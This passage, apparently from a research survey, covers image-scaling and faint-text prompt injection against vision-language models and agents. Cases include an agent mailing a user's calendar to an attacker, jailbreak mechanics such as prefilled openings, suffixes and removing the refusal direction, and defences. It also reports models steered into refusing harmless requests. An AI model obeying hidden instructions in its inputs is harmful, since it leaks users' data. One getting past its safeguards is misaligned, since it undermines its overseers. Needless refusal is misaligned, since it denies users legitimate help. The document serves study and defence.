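|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 × 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
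| Bilinear | 2 × 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 × 4 | 100%, with unequal weights | 25% |
| Area | The whole block | 100% | 100% |

The share of pixels that the software uses falls with the square of the reduction factor, so a very large upload gives an attacker more unused pixels in which to preserve the harmless-looking picture, even with bicubic scaling.

### Sheep that became wolves

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, first turned this effect into an automated attack on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. The nine popular models they examined each accepted only one image size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Cameras rarely produce such sizes. For example, NVIDIA offered a self-driving model that needed images of 200 by 66 pixels, but none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced that size. The sample programs the researchers examined resized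 images without the programmer having to request it.

In the main example, a person sees a picture of a sheep, but the software shrinks it into a picture of a wolf, which the classifier labels "White Wolf". The attack worked with the default scaling methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three widely used programming frameworks.

The researchers then tried commercial services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose internal workings they couldn't see. They collected 935 pictures in 17 categories, none showing sheep or similar animals, and hid the same sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely answer for every picture. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and the three Chinese ones had begun to fix it when the paper appeared.

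These figures measure the services' answers, not how many people would have spotted the sheep. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of pictures work badly. For example, if someone hides a black image in a white one, a viewer may notice the dark dots. The attack also works only if the image is shrunk enough, and cropping or blurring the image before it is shrunk can make the attack fail.

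Researchers had already studied adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a particular model to misclassify them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a scaling attack would succeed even on a network that resisted adversarial examples, because the network receives a picture of a wolf and correctly classifies it as a wolf.

Xiao and colleagues worried that someone could use the technique to get a forbidden picture past a website's content filter, or to prepare a scanned contract that reads differently in two browsers, since browsers also resize images. An attacker could also tamper with a public collection of training images. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examined this kind of tampering. A person who inspects the collection sees ordinary pictures, but the model trains on the reduced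 copies, which can contain something else. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had done this.

### The cause and the first defences

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explained why the attack works on so many scaling methods. Shrinking combines smoothing and sampling. The program takes a weighted average of the pixels within a small window, then moves the window forward a certain distance to compute the next pixel. Smoothing is supposed to prevent aliasing, but if the steps are longer than the window is wide, the window skips some pixels entirely. In one of the paper's illustrations, only three of nine pixels affect the result.

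The remedy is to widen the window when the reduction is larger. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three common image libraries and found that, for bilinear and bicubic scaling, OpenCV and TensorFlow used a fixed window, while Pillow widened it in proportion to the reduction. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method still read a single pixel. Bilinear scaling could therefore be easy to attack in one program but not in another.

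Developers could avoid this vulnerability by accident. In *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Johann Rehberger describes trying the attack on Husky AI, his own image classifier, years before he extracted e-mails from Copilot. It failed because he had already replaced OpenCV's default resizing with the Python Imaging Library, without knowing that this affected security. He adds that developers who keep OpenCV can fix the problem by choosing a different scaling method in its settings.

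Quiring and colleagues tested the libraries with 600 photographs, hiding another photograph in each. They reduced the images' width and height by factors of 2 to 10. To succeed, an attack had to make the classifier recognise the hidden photograph without letting people see it in the full-size image.

Excluding area scaling, which the researchers tested separately, the attack almost always made the classifier recognise the hidden picture, succeeding 87% of the time even with Pillow's bilinear scaling. Thirty-six participants also looked at samples of the attack images and chose which subjects they could recognise. They missed most of the hidden pictures with OpenCV and TensorFlow when the scaling factor exceeded 5, but always found them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, because the attacker had to change so many pixels that the hidden picture showed through.

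Area scaling also resisted attacks, even those the researchers designed specifically for it. These attacks could make the small copy show any picture, but they largely destroyed the original. One version changed about half of the pixels in most images and never fewer than 28%. Choosing an original that already resembled the hidden picture didn't make the attack succeed. However, area scaling takes longer than copying single pixels and can blur details that a model needs.

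For developers who have to keep a vulnerable scaling method, Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image before scaling it. Their filter replaces each pixel that the scaling method will read with the median of the pixels around it. A single black pixel in a light area barely changes the median, and an attacker would have to change roughly half of the surrounding pixels to control it.

The filter stopped every standard attack in the study. After filtering, the classifier gave the original picture's label for at least 99.6% of the attack images, and its answers on untouched images changed only about 1% of the time. The filter also worked against attacks that took it into account until the attacker could rewrite about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and the manipulation was already clearly visible at 20%. A faster version picks a random neighbour instead of the median, but with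 some scaling methods it changed the classifier's answer on about 10% of untouched images. Both versions ran much faster than the classifier.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reached a similarly optimistic conclusion. It found that only some popular preprocessing methods were vulnerable by default. Turning on anti-aliasing smoothed the image enough before sampling to remove the threat as the paper defined it, and reduced performance by a couple of percent.

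Other proposals were less convincing. Xiao and colleagues suggested rejecting every image that isn't already the right size, which they admitted would be impractical for most websites. They also suggested deleting random rows and columns before scaling so that an attacker can't predict which pixels will remain, though this can damage the picture. A program could also detect attacks by checking whether the small copy and the original show unrelated content. But Quiring and colleagues preferred prevention, because detection leaves open what to do with a suspicious image.

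The early studies give good reason to think that proper smoothing defeats the classifier attack, but weaker evidence that it defeats hidden text. To fool a classifier, an attacker has to replace one whole scene with another, whereas hidden text only has to be legible. Quiring and colleagues noticed that area scaling and Pillow left faint traces of the hidden picture in the small copy. The traces were too weak for their classifier to recognize the hidden subject, but a model that reads text well might still make out faint letters, which their tests didn't cover.

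### A picture that sent out a calendar

An attacker who fools a classifier can cause, at most, a wrong label and whatever a person or program does because of it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can also read a sentence in an image. If the model is part of an agent, it may follow instructions in that sentence.

In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack on Gemini CLI. The researchers had connected it to Zapier through MCP, a standard for giving models access to outside tools, so that Gemini could read the user's Google Calendar and send messages. Zapier's default settings marked the connection as trusted, so Gemini CLI did not ask the user for approval before using these tools.

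The user then uploaded the picture. Gemini CLI, which runs in a text window, showed no preview of the reduced copy. Gemini followed the instructions in that copy and used Zapier to send calendar entries to the attacker's e-mail address.

The image hid the instructions from the user and from any filter that ran before downscaling. The demonstration gives no sign that hiding them made Gemini more likely to follow them, and the same text in plain view might have worked just as well on the model. Trail of Bits doesn't report testing visible text, so we don't know how much the concealment added. Someone uploading forty photographs of receipts for an expense claim may miss even visible text.

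The attack also depended on Gemini following the instructions in the image's text. Tracebit exploited the same weakness with a licence file, and Rehberger with an e-mail. If Gemini had only reported that the picture contained a request to send out the user's calendar, she would have discovered the attack.

The attack led to theft rather than just a wrong answer because the permission setting let Gemini CLI act without asking the user. If it had asked before each action, a user who wanted help with a picture would have seen a request to e-mail her calendar to a stranger. Changing the setting is the easiest of the three fixes and protects against more attacks. Better scaling would have stopped this picture but not the same instructions in a web page, while a confirmation request could have stopped both.

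The victim also had to upload the attacker's picture herself. This makes the attack harder to carry out than EchoLeak, which needed only an e-mail that the victim didn't have to open. Still, people regularly give assistants pictures they found online or received from someone else.

### The other products and Google's reply

Trail of Bits also got scaling attacks to work on five other products or interfaces:

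- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, used through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The original post describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. Trail of Bits adds in the abstract of a later conference talk that the hidden instructions triggered unauthorised tool use on Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. This is more serious than getting a model to read hidden text, but the harm depends on the tool. It could range from a nuisance, if the model sets a timer, to a disaster, if it sends a file.

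Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture instead of the shrunken one the model received, so a careful user could inspect it and be wrongly reassured. In a command-line program, the user at least knows that she can't see what the model receives, a limitation that SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* also stressed.

According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a short news summary for investors, Google acknowledged the demonstration's findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its product's default, secure configuration. Google reasoned that the attack works only if the user has overridden the safety settings.

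Google and Trail of Bits seem to be referring to different defaults. Google can fairly call automatic approval a departure from Gemini CLI's own settings, but it was the default in Zapier's setup. Users who followed that setup may not have realised they were giving up a protection. Google can't control other companies' instructions, but it does decide whether Gemini CLI accepts such a setting silently or warns the user first.

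Google's reply also doesn't address why Vertex AI Studio showed its users one image and gave the model another. Automatic approval explains how the calendar data leaked, but changing that setting wouldn't fix the mismatch between the images.

### What Trail of Bits recommends

Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid downscaling and limit the size of uploads instead, so that the model receives the same picture the user sees. This is simple and reliable, but many people would have to shrink their pictures before uploading them, because a modern phone takes photographs about 4,000 pixels wide. They could then check the smaller version for hidden text before uploading it.

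If a product must shrink or otherwise transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user what the model will receive, even in command-line and programming tools. A preview would have revealed the text in the calendar demonstration. The preview would need to appear at its actual size, because Xiao and colleagues found that a browser's resizing can change what an image appears to show. A preview doesn't help when nobody is there to look at it, such as when a program processes thousands of invoices overnight. In that case a filter could check the reduced copy, although it would still have to recognise the text as an attack.

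Trail of Bits considers choosing a safer scaling method insufficient. Some methods are more vulnerable than others, but the attack isn't limited to the three most common ones. This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the 2020 studies, which found that area scaling and anti-aliasing worked. Quiring and colleagues asked whether an attacker could hide one photograph in another, while Trail of Bits is advising companies whose agents have access to people's accounts. For those companies, a safer scaling method is easy to adopt and worth having, but a mistake in it shouldn't be enough to expose someone's calendar.

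The recommendation Trail of Bits considers strongest is that text in an image, or in any other input, should not be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. The conference abstract also mentions the "action selector pattern", one of several general designs that restrict what an agent can do.

### From pictures to sound

Trail of Bits expects that phones and other small devices may be more vulnerable than the systems it tested, because they more often require images of a fixed size and their standard software tends to include weaker scaling methods. Apart from its test on Google Assistant, the company left checking this prediction for future work.

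At the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025, Trail of Bits extended the idea to other kinds of processing, including audio. Software often reduces the number of measurements per second in a digital recording before a model processes it. If the software doesn't first remove the highest frequencies, they can reappear as lower ones, just as fine dots can turn into a solid patch in a shrunken picture. The model could then receive different sounds from the ones a person hears in the original recording. The talk also covered dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. The abstract lists these as possible routes for prompt injection but gives no success rates for them.

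Xiao and colleagues compared their work with an earlier attack, DolphinAttack, in which researchers transmitted voice commands that Siri and Google Now picked up, at frequencies too high for people to hear.

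## How well hidden image instructions work in later tests

Trail of Bits' demonstration with Gemini CLI did not show how often hidden instructions in images work. Researchers have since tested several kinds of hidden text and reported success rates from a few per cent to 91%. The rates differ largely because some studies counted a success when the model read the hidden text, and others when it obeyed the text. None measured how often private data leaked.

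### A test with 300 pictures

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 pictures on four commercial vision-language models. A program generated heavily textured scenes, such as a coral reef or a basket of coffee beans, and hid a short command in each one's pattern of light and dark. The paper's example commands are one to three words long, such as an order to click a delete button.

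The researchers gave each model each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and asked it to describe the picture and any text in it. Then they shrank the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and asked again. An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer about the small picture included the hidden command and its answer about the large one did not. The researchers used another language model, given only the answers, to check for the command. They finalized all 300 pictures before testing any of the four models, so they couldn't select the ones that happened to work.

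| Model | Shrunk to 64 × 64 | Shrunk to 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average fell to 6.85% at 224 by 224 pixels and to 5.60% at 336 by 336. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel size a stress test and don't claim that products shrink images that far. A 64-by-64-pixel image is about as big as a desktop icon, and an assistant that shrank every upload to that size couldn't be used to read invoices.

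Every picture started at 512 pixels, so the larger copies were also shrunk by a smaller ratio. We therefore don't know how much of the decline came from the final size and how much from the ratio. An attacker could get the same eightfold reduction at a larger final size by starting with a picture 4,096 pixels wide and letting the software shrink it to 512, but the study didn't test this.

These pictures also work differently from the one Trail of Bits made, which had its text in the few pixels the scaling software keeps. Here the letters are large shapes that cover many pixels, and the fine texture on top seems to keep the model from recognising them. Shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the shapes, much as squinting does for a person.

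### Text that models miss and people can read

A user might therefore notice the command in the large picture. Zhao and colleagues say that they measured models' answers and make no claim about what people can see.

People can read some text hidden in images far better than models can. For *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 pictures from a working content moderation system. Most were profile photos, with text such as web domains, contact details and slogans drawn into the coarse structure of the image. Six people transcribed the text and scored 98.6 out of 100 for similarity to the correct version. On the same pictures, Claude Opus 5 scored 22, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18 and GPT-6 Astra 8. Reducing the pictures to an eighth of their width and height raised Gemini's score to 28 and hardly changed the other two.

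Whoever made those pictures presumably wanted people to read them, so the result doesn't prove that people could read the commands in Zhao's coral reef pictures. But it does show that a model's failure to find text is poor evidence that a user would miss it. Zhao's test better fits a system in which a filter model, rather than a user, inspects the full-size picture and passes a smaller copy to the assistant.

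It is also unclear how well the newest models read such text after the image is shrunk. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 112 pictures with hidden words or objects. When asked directly about the full-size pictures, the models found at most 5.36% of the hidden items. When the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models found 91% to 100%. But if a model failed the first question, the researchers could ask a second one that named the hidden content, which may have raised the scores. When Peng and colleagues tested newer models on the same benchmark at an eighth of the original size, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34%, Claude Opus 5 20% and GPT-6 Astra 12.5%. The 58.75% average may therefore be too high for the flagship models of autumn 2026.

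### Comparing what a model reads at several sizes

Ordinary writing gets harder to read as a picture shrinks, so text that appears only in smaller copies is suspicious. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, on this idea. A model reads the picture at 512 pixels and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) with three scaling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text missing from the 512-pixel version appears consistently in the smaller copies.

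The researchers set the defense's thresholds using 30 attack pictures and 30 clean ones, then tested it on 70 new pictures of each kind. The defense cut the number of successful attack pictures from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%) and rejected none of the clean pictures.

The attacker then got access to the finished detector and one round of retraining on pictures that had slipped past it. On 40 new attack pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected 27.5% of the attacks, down from 40% before the retraining. But the retrained attack was also weaker when there was no defense, so the attacker gained nothing overall. One round is a mild test, and these results don't show how often attacks would succeed if a patient attacker kept adapting.

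Standard image processing made no measurable difference. On 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and between 67% and 69% after blurring, compression, median filtering, random masking or area scaling. Area scaling and median filtering had stopped the attacks that Quiring and colleagues tested because those attacks relied on isolated pixels. Both methods leave larger shapes such as letters intact. A developer who has fixed the scaling flaw that Trail of Bits exploited may still be exposed to this attack.

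The evidence for ScaleGuard is promising but limited. A detector that makes no mistakes on 70 clean pictures could still have a false-alarm rate of about 4%, or 40,000 wrongly rejected pictures a day on a service that receives a million. The clean pictures were also matched to the attack scenes, so they don't show how ScaleGuard would handle ordinary uploads. For instance, it could well flag a poster that spells out a word in hundreds of tiny photographs.

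Cost is another problem, since each upload needs ten readings, and the paper doesn't report how long they take.

The results also depended heavily on the grader. The main grader for these tests accepted partial matches. When the researchers required an exact match, the attack's success rate without a defence dropped from 61.4% to 15.7%, and the ScaleGuard detector reduced it further to 5.7%. These rates aren't comparable with the 58.75% average because the tests used a different target, a small Qwen model.

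### Chameleon's higher figures

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher success rates. It describes a program that alters a large picture, checks how the model responds and keeps adjusting the picture until the attack works or the program reaches a limit. In the results tables, two versions of the program succeeded in 87 and 91 of 100 trials, while the abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%.

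Neither figure is a general rate, because the tests covered only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 pictures. The researchers acknowledge both limitations. The program also got repeated attempts with feedback on each picture, whereas Zhao's pictures had to work without being adjusted for the target model.

It also isn't clear what counted as a success. The paper separately reports how often the model gave "unintended classifications or responses", and these rates are the same 87% and 91%. If any changed answer counted as a success, some of the images may have confused the model without conveying an instruction.

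Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent or missing from its tables. The abstract gives a 32.1% success rate for a simpler attack used as a comparison and says the main attack reduced the accuracy of multi-step decisions by over 45%, but neither result appears in a table. One version of the program reportedly needed an average of 23.4 rounds, each requiring an answer from the model, but made only 12.47 requests per trial. The paper also calls the changes to the pictures imperceptible without having tested this on people. Chameleon justifies testing the attack on more models, but a company shouldn't base a risk estimate on it.

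### Faint text at full size

An attacker can also hide text without scaling, by printing it in nearly the same colour as its background. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) tested this on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model, LLaVA-NeXT with 72 billion parameters, had to choose the animal's breed from four options, and the faint text was an instruction to name a particular wrong one. Without the text, the model answered 91% of the questions correctly.

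When Zhu let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the model named the attacker's breed for up to 37.6% of the photographs. This rose to 65.4% with a limit of 16 and 76.6% with a limit of 32. These are the best results across several font sizes and numbers of repetitions, so a first attempt would probably do worse. Zhu describes the text as hard to notice but, like Zeeshan and Satti, didn't test this with people.

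In a preliminary experiment, Zhu put visible instructions on a picture of a tiger and tested it on models of different sizes. All of them could read the text. The smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, ignored an instruction to say hello instead of describing the picture, while LLaVA 72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 followed it. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to pretend that the tiger was a cat. Zhu concludes that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This is plausible, but the experiment used only one picture, and the models differed in much more than size.

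Hidden instructions usually work less often when they are harder to see. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, placed instructions in photographs and checked whether GPT-4-turbo wrote a meaningless string instead of describing the scene. Bright purple text worked up to 100% of the time. The best low-contrast version reached 64%, and two methods that blended the letters more closely into the background peaked at 25% and 10%. These rates may overstate how well the attack works in ordinary use, because the researchers sent the photographs without a user question that could compete with the hidden instruction.

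Text size, like contrast, affects how often these attacks work. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports on jailbreaks that presented 1,000 harmful requests as pictures of text. The smallest text almost never worked, and even readable pictures were less effective than typed requests on two of the four models. On GPT-4o, the pictures succeeded 8% of the time and typed requests 36%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pictures succeeded 22% of the time and typed requests 47%. A low success rate can mean that the model couldn't read the request or that it read the request and refused. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) treats these as separate factors. A model that resists these attacks only because it reads images poorly could become vulnerable when its developer improves its ability to read them.

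Faint text has also worked against a product, Perplexity's Comet browser. Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed on 21 October 2025 that Comet could pick up instructions from screenshots. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the attacker puts pale blue text on a yellow background in a web page. When a user asks Comet about a screenshot of the page, software extracts the faint text and passes it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model can then follow the attacker's instructions using the browser's tools, in accounts where the user is logged in.

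Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October. Brave's post gives no success rate. It also describes a flaw in another browser, Fellou, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but treated visible ones as trusted input. Fellou sent a page's text to the model when a user merely asked it to open the page.

### Reading, obeying and losing data

To steal data with a picture, an attacker needs the model to read the instruction, then to obey it, and finally to have both access to something private and a way to send it out. The chance of a theft is the product of three probabilities:

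P(theft) = P(read) × P(obey, if read) × P(data leaves, if obeyed).

Zhao and colleagues measured the first two with web agents based on Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o. Each agent visited a page containing one of the hidden-text pictures, a form with harmless controls, and ten elements that belonged to the attacker. A run counted as harmful if the agent used one of the attacker's elements or typed text the attacker wanted.

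| | Gemini-3-Flash, baseline | Gemini-3-Flash, attack pictures | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the hidden text | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Took a harmful action | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

Whenever an agent took a harmful action in a run with attack pictures, it had also reported the hidden text. So about one in 17 of the Gemini runs that read the command then acted on it, as did about one in eight of the GPT-4o runs. If each column covers all 300 pictures, harmful actions rose from 7 runs to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, increases small enough that they could be due to chance.

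The test probably overstated how often agents would notice hidden text in normal use, because they were told to look for and identify hidden text or elements. They were also told to use the controls on the page, so an agent that clicked one of the attacker's buttons may have been trying to follow its instructions. The paper doesn't define the baseline, but the baseline pictures presumably contained hidden text too, since Gemini reported some in more than a third of the runs.

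Attacks through images can succeed far more than 4% of the time. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired, whose buttons led to harmful pages or downloads. Without defences, a model with only 8 billion parameters completed the harmful action in about 90% of runs. The pop-ups were fully visible and looked like something the agent had to deal with before continuing its task, whereas Zhao's commands were unrelated to the task. The result also suggests that the size limit Zhu found in older models no longer offers much protection.

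Neither study gave the model access to real private data. Zhao's agents clicked on test elements, and the pop-up study used local copies of websites and invented passwords. The third probability depends mostly on the product around the model. It is zero for a chatbot that can only describe a photograph and has no private data in its context, even if it follows the hidden text. It was close to 1 in the Gemini CLI demonstration, where the agent didn't have to ask the user first.

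## Why refusal training suppresses answers without removing them

A chat model that refuses a request can often still write the answer. ChatGPT had memorised thousands of passages that it almost never recited in normal use, and the models that Li and Liu tested could produce the harmful text they usually withheld. Researchers have explained this in terms of probabilities in general, the opening words of an answer, and the model's internal activity. These explanations are compatible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

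### A small chance and a long enough prompt

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will make it do so.

One analysis treats a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. This is a reasonable starting point, since models learn from text by all sorts of people. Before anyone enters a prompt, the badly behaved writer has a small share of the mixture, α. Alignment training may shrink α without bringing it to zero.

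A prompt changes each writer's share, because the model continues a text as its probable author would. Suppose the bad writer starts with a share of one in a million, and he is 150 times more likely than the good writer to write each sentence of the prompt. After three sentences, the odds are more than three to one in his favour.

The proof requires that every sentence have a true score for the behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The bad writer's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two writers must also remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence by the bad writer adds, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that he is the author. Then for any small number ε, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

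(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

Because of the logarithm, making the bad writer a million times rarer means the attacker needs only 13.8/β more sentences, which is fewer than three if β is 5. Generating *n* replies and showing only the best-behaved one doesn't help much either, since the attacker then needs only log(*n*)/β more sentences.

However, even if such a prompt exists, it may be long or hard to find. If α is one in a million, ε is 0.1 and β is only 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of about 1,750 sentences. Even a short prompt could be hard to find. The proof takes its sentences from the bad writer, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can extract this writer from a real model.

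Researchers approximated a disagreeable persona by training a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave that way. About three sentences of text from this copy made the normal chat model disagreeable too, and a standing instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Short prompts can therefore bring out some unwanted behaviours. But the experiments covered only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model may resist more strongly when someone asks how to make a weapon.

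The hardest assumption to accept is that the bad writer stays bad whatever the prompt. Any model can in theory be divided into two writers, but there may be no division in which one of them always behaves badly. A model gives every string of tokens some tiny probability, including a correct proof of an unsolved theorem, but that doesn't mean the right prompt would make it write like a brilliant mathematician.

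Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with a prompt.

### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest much as it was.

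Researchers tested this by comparing how the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B predicted each token in harmful answers to 330 requests. For both models, the two versions' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

This comparison is not conclusive by itself, because text often becomes easier to predict as it goes on, and two models might therefore agree more at later positions whatever their training. The experiments that changed the opening words are better evidence. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had no refusal training, but it had evidently learned that people who begin this way don't go on to help.

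The chat version of Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when asked directly. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Refusal training can change only the first few tokens of a response because that is enough to make a harmful answer rare. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first token's probability from 50% to 0.1%, the answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the model would still complete it fluently after that token.

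Ordinary training data doesn't teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful one and then refuse mid-sentence. Developers also train models by scoring the answers the models produce, but a model that always refuses immediately never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to abandon.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote such unnatural examples themselves. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came immediately. Otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful. GPT-4 judged whether the replies in the tests were harmful:

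| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-generated suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older model, a judge preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

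The extra training nearly eliminated the weakness it was designed to fix, which is good evidence that the weakness was real. But a suffix still worked on almost one request in five, so either the training did not go deep enough or suffixes also exploit something else. The model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

To keep fine-tuning from undoing refusal training, the researchers limited how much it could change the first five tokens of the model's answers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples normally raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the limit, the rate rose only to 4.6%, and the model still learned harmless tasks, such as summarising conversations, about as well as without it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could use this method, but an attacker with their own copy of the model could leave the limit out.

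Later training methods also suppress harmful tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the strength of this suppression between token positions 20 and 100, where its staged training averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer.

However, "shallow" can be a misleading description of what happens inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harmful text get clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signals were weak at the answer's ordinary tokens but strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally introduces the assistant's turn. A model may therefore detect the harm throughout its answer but refuse only at the start.

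### Directions in a model's internal activity

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers, much as "north-east" is a fixed combination of moving north and moving east.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction in that activity that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models answered many harmful requests, and their scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

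Arditi and colleagues also examined how one suffix got past refusals in a small Qwen model. With the suffix attached, harmful requests produced about as little activity along the refusal direction as harmless ones. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contributed most to refusal shifted most of their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. This plausibly explains how added text can suppress a refusal, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one model. The researchers also caution that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as "harm" or "danger".

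Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, investigated where in a model the decision to refuse takes place, testing seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models by adjusting their logits. Llama 3.1 seemed to process harmful and harmless requests almost identically for 95% of its layers, while Qwen 2.5 began to treat them differently after about 40%. They conclude that refusal in Llama is a thin wrapper around unchanged abilities and that Qwen's earlier decision makes it more robust.

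The paper's results only partly support this. At the strongest setting, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 68.5% of the time, compared with more than 96% for the Llama models. But with a different set of requests and a weaker setting, it reached 90%, close to Llama's 95%.

The comparison with the earlier method, from Arditi and colleagues, is also doubtful. Ratnakar and Vats report 73% success on Llama 2, against 22.6% for the earlier method. But the 22.6% was measured with Llama's standard safety instructions in the prompt. Without them, the earlier method reached 79.9%. Ratnakar and Vats describe a neutral instruction for their own baseline, so their method may have had no advantage.

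They also reversed the adjustment to use it as a defence, which cut the largest Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 68.8% to 9.4%. They checked that the replies remained readable, but report no test of how many harmless requests the strengthened models refused.

Strengthening one kind of refusal tends to strengthen the others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) identified separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. Most of the directions were only moderately similar, and a few pairs had almost nothing in common. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

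The main difference was in how the models refused. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found something similar in Gemma 2 9B in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. Strengthening one direction made the model replace phrases like "as a language model" with warnings of harm, but it still refused.

When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction therefore doesn't explain all refusals. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. It also cites work by Zhao and others (2025), unrelated to the hidden-text pictures, which found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering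 it.

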